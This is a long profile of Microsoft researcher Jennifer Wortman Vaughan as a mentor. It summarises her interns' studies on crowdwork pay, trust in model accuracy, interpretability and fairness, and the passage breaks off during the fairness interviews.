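# Jennifer Wortman Vaughan as a mentor of human-centered AI researchers

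## Wortman Vaughan's path from learning theory to studies of people, and her record as a mentor

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York who studies how people use AI systems. She earned her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2009 under Michael Kearns, a machine learning theorist. After a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, she taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and in October 2012 she joined Microsoft's newly opened New York laboratory. Several dozen students have since worked with her there, most of them for a single summer, and many now hold university posts.

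She trained in two mathematical fields, learning theory and algorithmic economics. Learning theory is the study of what a program can learn from data, and how efficiently. Algorithmic economics is the study of markets and incentives using the tools of computer science, usually on the assumption that people have well-defined preferences. A typical subject is the prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Most of her present work belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, which relies on experiments, interviews and observation. It also belongs to responsible AI, the research and company practice aimed at making AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. Crowdsourcing, which means giving small paid tasks to many people online, for example on Amazon Mechanical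 Turk, falls between her old work and her new work, because a theorist can study how to set the pay and an experimenter can recruit the workers as subjects.

### Seven mentees

Wortman Vaughan began as a theorist and later turned to studying people, but most of the seven researchers at the center of this account did not first learn to study people from her. Kenneth Holstein came from Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute and had a first degree in psychology, according to his Siebel Scholars profile, *Kenneth Holstein*. Ming Yin had been using behavioral data to study online labor markets, according to Purdue University's *Professor Ming Yin*. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh was well into a doctorate on interactive and interpretable machine learning. Harmanpreet Kaur had already published on crowdsourcing and spent two summers with other mentors at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

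Their roles differed too. A research intern is a student, usually a doctoral student, who joins a company's lab for a limited project and keeps a university adviser throughout. A postdoc is a research job taken after the doctorate, commonly for a year or two. A doctoral supervisor guides one student for years and shares responsibility for the dissertation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's CV lists five years at the University of Colorado Boulder with Jordan Boyd-Graber as adviser, three months in 2017 as an intern under Wortman Vaughan, and then two years as a postdoc at Microsoft Research. Yin also returned to the New York lab as a postdoc in 2017–2018, according to Purdue University's faculty profile, *Ming Yin*.

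It is less clear whether to call these two "her" postdocs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh names a supervisor for each internship but none for the postdoc. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's personal home page places the postdoc in two of the lab's groups, computational social science and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics).

The table combines these records with Wortman Vaughan's own publication list, whose first heading is *Transparency and Control for Generative AI*. In the last column, trust means a person's attitude toward an AI system, and reliance means acting on its output. Overreliance means acting on wrong output. Appropriate reliance means acting on output when it is right and not when it is wrong.

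| Mentee | Background on arrival | Role and dates | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien-Ju Ho | Computer science, UCLA | Doctoral student 2010–2015; intern 2013 and 2014 | Four on assigning and paying for crowdwork (2012–2016) |
| Ming Yin | Crowdsourcing and behavioral data, Harvard | Intern 2015; Microsoft postdoc 2017–2018 | Two: communication among crowdworkers (2016); accuracy and trust (2019) |
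| Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh | Interactive and interpretable machine learning, Colorado Boulder | Intern 2017; Microsoft postdoc 2018–2020 | Three: facial recognition (workshop paper, 2020); interpretability (2021); a 15-author article on computing during COVID-19 (2021) |
| Kenneth Holstein | HCI, Carnegie Mellon | Intern 2018 | One: what practitioners need for fairness (2019) |
| Harmanpreet Kaur | HCI and crowdsourcing, Michigan | Intern 2019 | Two: data scientists' use of interpretability tools (2020); a framework for explanations (2021) |
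| Helena Vasconcelos | Undergraduate, Stanford | Intern 2022 | One: uncertainty in AI code completions (2025, first version 2022) |
| Sunnie Kim | Doctoral student, Princeton | Intern 2023 | Two: expressions of uncertainty (2024); appropriate reliance (2025) |

### How she came to study people

In a podcast that Microsoft Research (2025) released for the 20th Women in Machine Learning workshop, Wortman Vaughan described her change of field to Hanna Wallach, now a vice president at the company. The two met when Wortman Vaughan visited Penn as a prospective doctoral student and the faculty had told Wallach, a visiting student from Cambridge, to recruit her. Wallach joined the New York lab a year or two after Wortman Vaughan did, and they began doing research together several years after that.

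Wortman Vaughan recalled that she was already interested in people and AI as a doctoral student, but the people in her models were "mathematically ideal". They had definite preferences and beliefs and behaved accordingly. She liked the neatness of writing down a model that contained all the assumptions and deriving the rest from it. But when people at conferences asked about her work, she found she did not much want to talk about it. Jennifer Chayes, a former director of the lab, suggested that she sort her recent projects into those she had enjoyed doing and those she liked talking about afterwards, and look for the overlap. Wortman Vaughan credits that advice with changing her whole approach to research.

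The other push came from a panel in Washington in about 2016. This was probably the Technology Policy Institute's event in September 2016, the only panel from that year in Wortman Vaughan's published CV (2024). Someone there predicted that AI systems would soon be good enough to remove all uncertainty from decisions. She thought this was irresponsible and complained about it when she got back to New York to Wallach, who was receptive. Wallach had trained in Bayesian statistics, which requires analysts to state their assumptions and quantify uncertainty.

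Their conversations led them to new machine learning papers on interpretability. The term should refer to how well the relevant people can understand what a model does, for a stated purpose. The papers specified neither the people nor the purpose, and researchers declared models interpretable without ever testing them with people.

So the two began to run controlled experiments, randomly assigning people to different conditions and comparing what they did. The first, with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and two Microsoft colleagues, Jake Hofman and Dan Goldstein, was what she calls "a gateway project" into HCI. The interviews on AI fairness that she and others conducted with Holstein had a similar effect on her. The senior researchers were new to this kind of qualitative study, which relies mainly on interviews, observation or open answers rather than measurement. According to Wallach, she, Wortman Vaughan,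 Miroslav Dudík and Hal Daumé all learned a great deal about HCI from Holstein, their intern.

This recollection is nearly a decade old, and it suggests a cleaner turning point than her publications do. Wortman Vaughan co-authored behavioral experiments on voting in networks with Kearns and others as early as 2009. Her paper with Ho on paying for high-quality crowdwork appeared in 2015, the same year as Yin's internship, so she was studying real workers before she was provoked on the panel. She also kept publishing theory afterwards, including journal papers on wagering and forecasting as late as 2023 and 2024. Her focus seems to have shifted from how to get good information out of people, by paying them or letting them bet, which was the subject of much of her earlier work, to what people make of the information a machine gives them.

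Wallach co-authored Yin's paper on trust, Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experimental paper on interpretability, and the main papers with Holstein and Kaur, so Wortman Vaughan's influence on these four mentees is hard to separate from Wallach's.

### One dissertation and 39 interns

Wortman Vaughan's May 2024 CV lists only one doctoral dissertation that she supervised, Ho's. She left for Microsoft two years after Ho started, but she kept an adjunct post at UCLA until 2016 and hosted Ho as an intern in New York for two summers before Ho finished the degree in 2015. Another doctoral student from her UCLA years, Shahin Jabbari, moved to Penn in 2013. The CV lists no later dissertations because company labs don't award degrees.

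The same CV lists 39 interns whom Wortman Vaughan "mentored or co-mentored" at Microsoft Research between 2013 and 2023. The mentoring was sometimes shared. Kaur, for example, names Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and Rich Caruana, a Microsoft specialist in interpretable models, as her mentors for the summer of 2019. Wortman Vaughan later sat on Kaur's dissertation committee at Michigan, and on those of two other former interns, Chara Podimata at Harvard and Mahsan Nourani at Florida.

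A newer page on her website, *Interns*, extends the list to 50 names, up to the summer of 2026. Four of the 50 came as undergraduates, including Vasconcelos. Nineteen now hold faculty posts, and two more, Zana Buçinca and Valerie Chen, are about to start theirs. That rate is impressive, but it is weak evidence about her mentoring because the lab chooses people who were likely to do well anyway. She writes on the page that a typical intern is a doctoral student who already has a strong publication record.

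The list is better evidence of her change of subject. Seven of the 11 interns who first came between 2013 and 2017 wrote theory papers with her, mostly on markets, bets and online learning. Among the 28 who came between 2018 and 2023, only Podimata and Lily Hu did. Hu's 2019 paper models what happens when some groups can manipulate a classifier more easily than others, so the theory had also moved toward fairness. Other interns of those years worked on fairness checklists for company teams (Michael Madaio), on how practitioners document their data (Liz Marquis), or on helping machine learning researchers admit the limitations of their papers (Jessie Smith).

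The theorists she mentored also deserve attention, though an account of her as a mentor of HCI researchers tends to leave them out. Rupert Freeman, who interned in 2016 and 2017 while a doctoral student at Duke, has produced six separate works with her, more than anyone in the table above. They cover wagering, forecasting competitions, the division of goods and the division of budgets. Freeman is now on the University of Virginia faculty.

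Rachel Cummings, who now teaches at Columbia, came from the California Institute of Technology in 2015 and studied prediction markets that protect traders' privacy. The results appeared in 2016 at the main conference on economics and computation. Nika Haghtalab, now at Berkeley, came as an intern from Carnegie Mellon in 2016 and worked with Wortman Vaughan and four others on learning algorithms for auction design. Their paper appeared at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and then in the *Journal of the ACM*. Haghtalab and Wortman Vaughan later organized two workshops together on learning from people who behave strategically.

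Wortman Vaughan studied exploration with Manish Raghavan, a Cornell student who came in 2017 and is now at MIT. An algorithm that recommends things must sometimes try an uncertain option to learn about it, and the person who receives that option may be worse off so that others can benefit. With two colleagues, they asked when users vary enough to make such deliberate trials unnecessary. Their first paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2018, and a longer journal article followed in 2023.

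Podimata's project studied "mathematically ideal people", in this case experts who know what they believe and want only influence over a forecast. A forecaster combines the experts' predictions and gives more weight to those who have done well. The forecaster's regret is the difference between its total error and that of the best single expert, and a "no-regret" method is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The standard guarantees take the experts' reports as given, but an expert who cares about influence may misreport a belief to gain weight. Podimata, Freeman, Wortman Vaughan and David Pennock therefore looked for methods that keep regret low and also make honesty each expert's best strategy. Podimata worked on this in 2019, the same year that Kaur, in the same lab, was watching data scientists misread the output of interpretability tools. Podimata is now at MIT.

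### Mentoring outside the lab's projects

Wortman Vaughan was the only woman in her entering class of 20 doctoral students at Penn, and when she joined the New York lab, she says, it consisted of 13 men and her. She was lonely at UCLA, though Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor in another department, mentored her. These experiences are the background to the Women in Machine Learning workshop, which she counts among the things she is proudest of.

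The idea for the workshop came up in a hotel room at the 2005 NeurIPS conference, the main annual meeting in machine learning, where five doctoral students tried to list the other women in the field and got to about ten names. Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and Lisa Wainer proposed a session to the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. The organizers turned it down, so the three held their own event in 2006, the day before that conference opened, and about 100 women came. The workshop later moved to NeurIPS so that students could attend both on one travel grant. In 2025 the workshop received more than 400 submissions.

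The organization behind the workshop now also runs a worldwide mentorship program with one-to-one meetings through the year, and about 50 mentors sign up annually. Wortman Vaughan has served on the organization's board and as a senior adviser, but she says in the Microsoft Research podcast that the founders cannot take credit for what the community has kept going. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, for example, was program and mentorship chair of the 2019 workshop.

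She created a mentoring program for postdocs at the New York lab in 2016 and was still organizing it in 2024. Yin and Poursabzi-Sangdeh were both postdocs while it was running. Her CV has only a line about it, so there is little basis for judging how it affected them.

Wortman Vaughan has said less than one might expect about how she works with younger researchers. Asked what she would tell herself of 20 years ago, she first advised speaking up, which she still finds hard and manages with copious notes, and choosing problems she wants to see solved. Her last piece of advice was to bring more people into the work, because in her experience the best research comes from people with different perspectives who challenge one another respectfully. Some of the people she works with have come to her through former interns. EPFL's *Ken Holstein* lists Wesley Deng among Holstein's doctoral graduates.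 Deng was Wortman Vaughan's intern in the summer of 2023 and wrote a paper with her on how industry researchers assess the possible harms of their own work. He has since joined Microsoft Research.

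## Chien-Ju Ho and Ming Yin: from paying crowdworkers to trust in machine predictions

Chien-Ju Ho's doctoral work at UCLA was about how to run a crowdsourcing market. Ho's first two papers with Wortman Vaughan, in 2012 and 2013, gave algorithms for assigning tasks to workers when the requester, who posts and pays for the work, has to learn the workers' skills along the way. Ho next studied how much to pay the workers.

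### Learning what to pay

A requester on Mechanical Turk sees the finished work but not how hard the workers tried. A bonus for good results should encourage effort, but the right bonus depends on how burdensome the workers find the effort, which the requester can't see either. In *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014), Ho, Wortman Vaughan and their Microsoft colleague Aleksandrs Slivkins worked out how a requester could learn to set good payments from the results alone. Ho did much of the research as an intern in New York.

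In their model, the requester posts a contract each round that sets a payment for every possible quality of result. A new worker then arrives at random from a pool the requester knows nothing about. For this worker, each level of effort has a cost and gives certain chances of good and bad results. The worker picks the level that maximizes expected payment minus cost, or declines the task. The requester sees the result, pays according to the contract, and can change the contract for the next worker.

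Take an invented example. Good work is worth 1 to the requester and bad work is worth nothing. A careless worker produces good work half the time, at no cost. Effort raises the chance to 0.9 but costs the worker 0.1. If the contract pays a bonus *b* for good work and nothing for bad work, effort adds 0.4*b* to what the worker can expect to earn. It is worth making only if 0.4*b* is at least 0.1, so the bonus must be at least 0.25. (Assume that a worker who is indifferent makes the effort.)

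| Bonus | Worker's choice | Chance of good work | Requester's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Careless | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Careless | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| 0.25 | Effort | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| 0.5 | Effort | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

A bonus of 0.2 is worse than no bonus, because the requester pays extra for good work that would have come anyway. A bonus of 0.5 gets the effort but pays more than necessary. The best bonus is exactly 0.25, and anything slightly lower doesn't get the effort. A requester who doesn't know the workers' costs can only find the best bonus by trying different ones and losing money on the bad ones.

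Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each contract is a machine, and there are infinitely many. Testing an evenly spaced grid of contracts can miss the best one if the grid is coarse, and wastes rounds on poor ones if it is fine. Slivkins and others had already designed "zooming" algorithms, which refine the grid only where the results look promising. Those algorithms require a known limit on how much the gain can differ between neighboring options, which a requester doesn't have. In the example, the gain jumps by 0.3 when the bonus reaches 0.25.

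The new algorithm, AgnosticZooming, gets around this by using a fact about the workers in the model: if the requester increases the extra payment for better results, the results get better or stay the same. So within any region of contracts, the most generous contract brings in the most value and costs the most, and the least generous brings in the least value and costs the least. The requester can therefore test just these two and get a limit on how much the gain varies anywhere in the region. The limit is the value at the generous end minus the payment at the stingy end, less the value at the stingy end minus the payment at the generous end. The algorithm then runs as follows:

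1. Start with one region that contains all the contracts.
2. In each round, score every region by its average gain so far, plus the estimated limit on variation, plus an allowance for sampling error. Choose the region with the highest score.
3. Offer the next worker one of that region's two extreme contracts, picked at random, and record the result and the payment.
4. Once the sampling error is small compared with the estimated variation, split the region into smaller ones. Return to step 2.

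Suppose the algorithm in the example has split the possible bonuses into a lower half, from 0 to 0.5, and an upper half, from 0.5 to 1. The limit on variation is (0.9 − 0) − (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.85 in the lower half and (0.9 − 0.45) − (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.45 in the upper half. The gains at the two ends average 0.475 in the lower half and 0.225 in the upper half. Ignoring sampling error, adding the limit and the average gives the lower half a score of 1.325 and the upper half 0.675, so the algorithm searches the lower half, where the best bonus is.

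Ho and colleagues proved a limit on the algorithm's regret, the gap between what the best fixed contract would have earned over all the rounds and what the algorithm earned. After *T* rounds, the regret is at most on the order of log *T* × *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)). The number *d* is small when few regions contain nearly optimal contracts and still need splitting. In one well-behaved case, where careless work is never good and the workers' costs vary smoothly, *d* is at most 1/2 and the regret grows roughly as *T*^(3/5). An evenly spaced grid cannot guarantee better than *T*^(3/4). With 100,000 workers, those figures are 1,000 and about 5,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

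In harder cases the algorithm is only about as good as the grid. It also suits only tasks with a few levels of quality, because the number of contracts to search grows very quickly as levels are added. In simulations of 5,000 rounds it matched or beat the grid, but a requester who knew the number of rounds could do about as well by choosing the grid's spacing accordingly.

The paper makes the usual economic assumption that workers are rational, but the proof needs only that workers as a group produce better results when the extra pay for better results goes up. Ho and Wortman Vaughan next studied whether real workers do this.

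### When bonuses improve the work

Some earlier studies on Mechanical Turk had found that bonuses improved the work, while others had found that neither bonuses nor higher pay improved it. For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and Wortman Vaughan worked with Siddharth Suri, a Microsoft researcher who had co-written a guide to running behavioral experiments on the platform. They used four tasks, with a standard base payment of 50 cents and usually a one-dollar bonus.

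The first task was proofreading. The researchers planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words and randomly assigned 1,000 workers to six conditions. Some workers could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar unconditionally. Both groups caught an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who got only the base payment, but total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional one.

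In half of the conditions, the researchers also promised to pay the base amount to anyone who found at least one mistake. When there was no bonus, this promise lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can normally reject poor work, and the worker then loses the payment and some reputation, so workers without the promise were probably careful partly to avoid rejection.

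Further proofreading experiments with 815 new workers varied the size of the bonus and the target. A five-cent bonus was too small to help, and larger bonuses brought gains that diminished as the bonus grew. Targets of 25% and 75% brought similar gains, though the gain at 25% was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a target of 100% brought no clear gain. The wording of the target also mattered: workers told to find 25% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers told to find five, although the two targets are nearly the same in an article with 20 mistakes.

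In the second task, workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. The researchers assigned 200 workers to each of four payment schemes. A dollar for getting 80% right produced better work than any other scheme, including a flat $1.50. Workers who learned of an unconditional extra dollar only after accepting the task did no better than those who knew the full amount from the start, so gratitude for a surprise doesn't seem to explain the gains from higher pay.

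Bonuses did little in the other two tasks. The 220 workers who transcribed handwriting were about 95% accurate without a bonus. The 400 who transcribed short recordings of heavily accented speech were only about 75% accurate without one, but the bonus didn't help either, perhaps because they couldn't make out the words however hard they tried.

Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses work when extra effort can improve the result. They used time as a rough measure of effort and found that slower workers did better in the first two tasks but not in the other two. This is only a correlation across four tasks, as they acknowledged, and some of the proofreading effects were barely significant. Still, requesters could cheaply check whether bonuses are likely to help by running a small pilot at fixed pay and seeing whether the people who take longer do better work.

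The theory's central assumption, that more pay for better results brings better results, held up in two tasks, and bonuses did no clear harm in the other two. The standard account of why it holds did not fare as well. In the standard model, the base payment is certain, so raising it gives nobody a reason to work harder, yet these workers did. Ho and colleagues therefore added the workers' beliefs to the model. A worker now chooses the quality *q* that maximizes

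*p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether the requester will pay. Someone who fears rejection has more to lose when the base payment is higher, and can relax when the requester guarantees it. The 2014 algorithm's guarantees still hold under the new model. Its workers still maximize something, but they no longer need to be right about the rules.

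Wortman Vaughan's contribution is easier to see here than in most of her collaborations. She supervised Ho's doctorate, and her early-career grant from the National Science Foundation helped pay for both papers. But the algorithm builds on Slivkins's earlier work, and Suri brought experience with experiments, which Ho's theory papers had not required. The papers do not record who had which idea.

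### Workers who know each other

One of the puzzling earlier results came from Ming Yin, then a doctoral student at Harvard. Yin tested bonuses on Mechanical Turk with Yu-An Sun and Yin's adviser, Yiling Chen, and they reported in 2013 that the size of the bonus made no difference to quality. Every worker could earn a bonus, which ranged from 4 to 32 cents on top of a base payment of one cent. Ho and colleagues suggested that even the smallest bonus might have been enough to get the workers' best effort.

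So Yin was already an experimenter before interning in New York in 2015. Chen may deserve more credit for that than Wortman Vaughan does. Wortman Vaughan's CV lists Chen as one of her own mentors at Harvard.

In Ho's model, workers are strangers who arrive one at a time, but interviews had shown that workers talked to and helped one another. Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, knew this from her project with Suri, which included 19 months of fieldwork in India and the United States. To measure how common such communication was, Yin, Gray and colleagues posted a paid task in which more than 10,000 workers reported whom they communicated with (*The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, 2016). Many workers appeared to be on their own, but the rest formed a substantial network, much of it organized around online forums. Gray and Suri later included Yin's map of the network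 in their book *Ghost Work* (2019).

Three years before Holstein's internship, Wortman Vaughan also worked on this project with someone who did interviews and fieldwork, although her own part was quantitative.

Ho and Yin later studied the subject together, without Wortman Vaughan. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), they let crowdworkers communicate with a partner during a task. Work done this way was significantly better than work done alone, but the experience did little to improve what the same workers later did by themselves.

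### How accuracy affects trust

Wortman Vaughan's publication list puts the study of worker networks under crowdsourcing and her next paper with Yin under transparency. Crowdworkers took part in both, but in the second they represented anyone who has to decide whether to trust a machine's predictions.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked whether users' trust in a model depends more on its stated accuracy or on the performance they observe. Developers commonly test a model on data held out from its training and state the accuracy, say 90%. The model may do worse in use, where the cases can be different, so what users observe may not match the stated figure.

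All three of their experiments used the outcomes of real speed dates. Participants read about two people who had met, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater wanted a second date. Then they saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 cases, they saw how accurate they and the model had been.

The researchers counted how often a participant's final answer matched the model's, and how often participants who had first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The researchers called both measures trust, though strictly they measure reliance, and they don't show whether participants were right to follow the model. At the end, participants also rated their trust, in the ordinary sense, on a scale from one to ten.

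The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The researchers had built models with each of these test accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 cases, so they could vary the figure without lying. The model was right in 80% of the first 20 cases. Before the feedback screen, people followed the model more if they had heard 90% or 95% than if they had heard a lower figure or none. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction. After the feedback, this fell to about 1.4%, though the effect was still statistically significant. Trust ratings showed the same pattern.

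Half of the participants also earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference. The bonus could reach $4 on top of a flat $1.50, and Yin and colleagues cited Ho's paper to support their view that people would notice it. They also named Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments on interpretability, from the same lab, as an inspiration for the design.

The second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested whether the result depended on the model being right 80% of the time. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy was 55% or 100%. The stated accuracy still affected how much people followed the model when the observed accuracy was 100%, but the researchers detected no effect when it was 55%, little better than chance.

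These two experiments could not directly compare models with different observed accuracies, because the cases or predictions differed. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, fixed this by varying the model's accuracy only in the first half (55%, 80% or 100%) and giving everyone the same predictions in the second half. People who had seen a more accurate model followed it more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. This time the stated accuracy also affected people who had seen the model get only 55% right, which seems to contradict the second experiment. Yin and colleagues suspected that they could detect this effect because the stated accuracies were further apart than before (50% and 90%, rather than 60% and 90%).

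More surprisingly, a further analysis found that every group in the first experiment followed the model more often after the feedback, including people who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This was probably because the participants had done worse themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten the model. The researchers therefore suggested asking people to make some predictions before they use a model, so that they know how accurate their own are. They had not planned to test this explanation, and it did not fit one group in the second experiment. People who had been told 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly follow the model more, even when they had scored below 55% themselves.

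### Later findings on accuracy

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, varied both a classifier's accuracy and how faithfully its explanations reflected what it did. They found that accuracy influenced trust more than explanations did. Yin and colleagues had found that what people said about their trust agreed with how they behaved, but in this study the two did not always match, so it is risky to use one as a measure of the other.

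In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Harini Suresh and colleagues wrote that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether performance figures are useful, or to whom. The 2019 experiments could not settle this because they measured how often people followed the model, not whether they made better decisions as a result.

At Purdue, Yin and Amy Rechkemmer later studied a more realistic display. Many systems show the model's confidence in each prediction as well as its overall accuracy. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave people both. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform. This supports and extends the main 2019 finding.

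The evidence still comes largely from laypeople making low-stakes predictions in short sessions. Yin and colleagues warned in 2019 that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently, and that people might judge a model differently after using it for months. The models in these studies also give a single answer that is either right or wrong, so an overall accuracy figure means more for them than for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions.

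### Where Ho and Yin went next

According to Wortman Vaughan's CV, Ho won UCLA's Google Outstanding Graduate Research Award, took a postdoc at Cornell and then joined the computer science faculty at Washington University in St. Louis. In 2016, Ho, Wortman Vaughan, her former adviser Michael Kearns and two others organized a workshop on the mathematical foundations of human computation, in which people do parts of a computation.

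Yin has been at Purdue since 2018 and is now an associate professor. An older Purdue profile lists Yin's primary interests as social computing and crowdsourcing. The current one lists human-computer interaction first and includes crowdsourcing as one way of using human judgment to improve machines. At the ACTION institute, a center for AI in cybersecurity based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Yin also leads research on how people and AI agents interact.

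Much of Yin's recent work is about people who make decisions with AI advice. One of Yin's 2024 papers looks at what happens when people judge their own abilities more accurately, a natural next step after the 2019 finding that people compare the model with themselves. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Yin and two coauthors, including the Purdue doctoral student Zhuoyan Li, proposed a way to predict how people will behave when an AI assists them. Li's home page lists another joint paper with Yin at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2026. Yin and Li return to mathematical models of people in this research, but they build theirs from records of what people did.

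## Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Kenneth Holstein and Harmanpreet Kaur: testing interpretability and fairness tools on people

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments varied how much people could see of a model's workings, whereas Yin's varied what people knew about its accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh came to New York in 2017 with a computer engineering degree from the University of Tehran and doctoral training in machine learning and language processing. The experiments were Wortman Vaughan's first project on interpretability and drew her into HCI.

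### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Researchers who wanted interpretable models usually built simple models with few inputs or added explanations to complex ones, but they did not agree on what "interpretable" meant. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treated interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change things that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, and then measure what people can do with the model. How interpretable a model is may depend on the user, since a regulator investigating a refused loan needs something different from a data scientist looking for a bug.

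The researchers measured three things: whether people could guess what the model would predict, whether they followed it when that would help them, and whether they corrected its large mistakes. Participants on Mechanical Turk estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The simpler of two models used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

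The other model added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw their model's formula, others saw only its predictions, and another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose ones that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

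After ten practice apartments, each participant judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were odd ones that exposed how the formula overvalues bathrooms. The simpler model priced one of them, an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, at $1,516,000.

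The first experiment had 1,250 participants. As expected, those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though participants would on average have done better by adopting the model's price. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

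The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the simpler model priced it at $1,190,000. People with no model estimated its price best, and people who could see a model's formula did worst.

The researchers ran three more experiments with new participants, partly to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the model? |
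|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing of the model | No difference detected |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no difference detected with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's. This "weight of advice" is 1 for someone who adopts the model's price and 0.5 for someone who goes halfway. It did not differ significantly between the two-input model with a visible formula and the eight-input model without one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no detectable difference either.

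Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people overlook the strange apartment while they were busy with the formula. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a warning about the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The experiment did not measure where people were looking, so overload is a likely but unproven cause. The researchers suggested warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone wants to see them.

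In Radical AI's *Designing for Intelligibility*, a 2020 podcast interview, Wortman Vaughan later said that seeing a model's workings and having fewer inputs had both made people worse at correcting mistakes. The experiments support the claim about seeing the workings but showed no strong effect of the number of inputs.

The results are also not a general argument against transparency. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the model's formula, which would have been much harder if the formula had been hidden. They tested one kind of model on one task, with laypeople, and some participants may have distrusted a model that used only two of the eight facts they were shown.

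A separate experiment supports the least surprising finding. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various models would predict for a given input and after a small change to it. People were less accurate when the model required more arithmetic operations. The tasks did not test whether people notice when a model is wrong.

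The apartment study appeared in 2021 at CHI, the main HCI conference. By then Poursabzi-Sangdeh had also written a workshop paper with Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and another former intern, Samira Samadi, calling for human-subject experiments in facial recognition. After the postdoc, Poursabzi-Sangdeh became a program manager in Aether, Microsoft's internal initiative on responsible AI, and advised on sensitive uses of AI as part of the job. Wortman Vaughan co-chaired Aether's working group on transparency. Microsoft's page *Forough Poursabzi* lists a more recent title, principal applied scientist, and describes work on the psychological risks of AI companions and chatbots.

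### The fairness interviews

Kenneth Holstein was supposed to spend an internship in 2018 designing a better interface for Fairlearn, a toolkit Microsoft was developing to measure and reduce unfairness in predictive models. Holstein began by asking practitioners at Microsoft and elsewhere what they did about fairness. Wallach recalled in the Microsoft Research podcast that their answers were so far from what the team expected that the team never carried out the original plan.

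For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies. The first six interviews were short conversations with product managers that left the meaning of "fairness" open. The other 29 people described each stage of their work and recalled times when their team had found a fairness problem. They then imagined going back to those moments with an oracle that could answer any question, which encouraged them to name needs that no existing tool could meet. The researchers grouped the remarks into themes and used these to write a survey, which 267 practitioners answered at least in part.

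Academic work on fairness mostly took the training data as given and adjusted the model, but practitioners tended to look at the data first. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried collecting more data. This could be difficult. One developer worked on an image captioning system that kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries, and the team couldn't simply add pictures because nobody on it knew what all those celebrities looked like.

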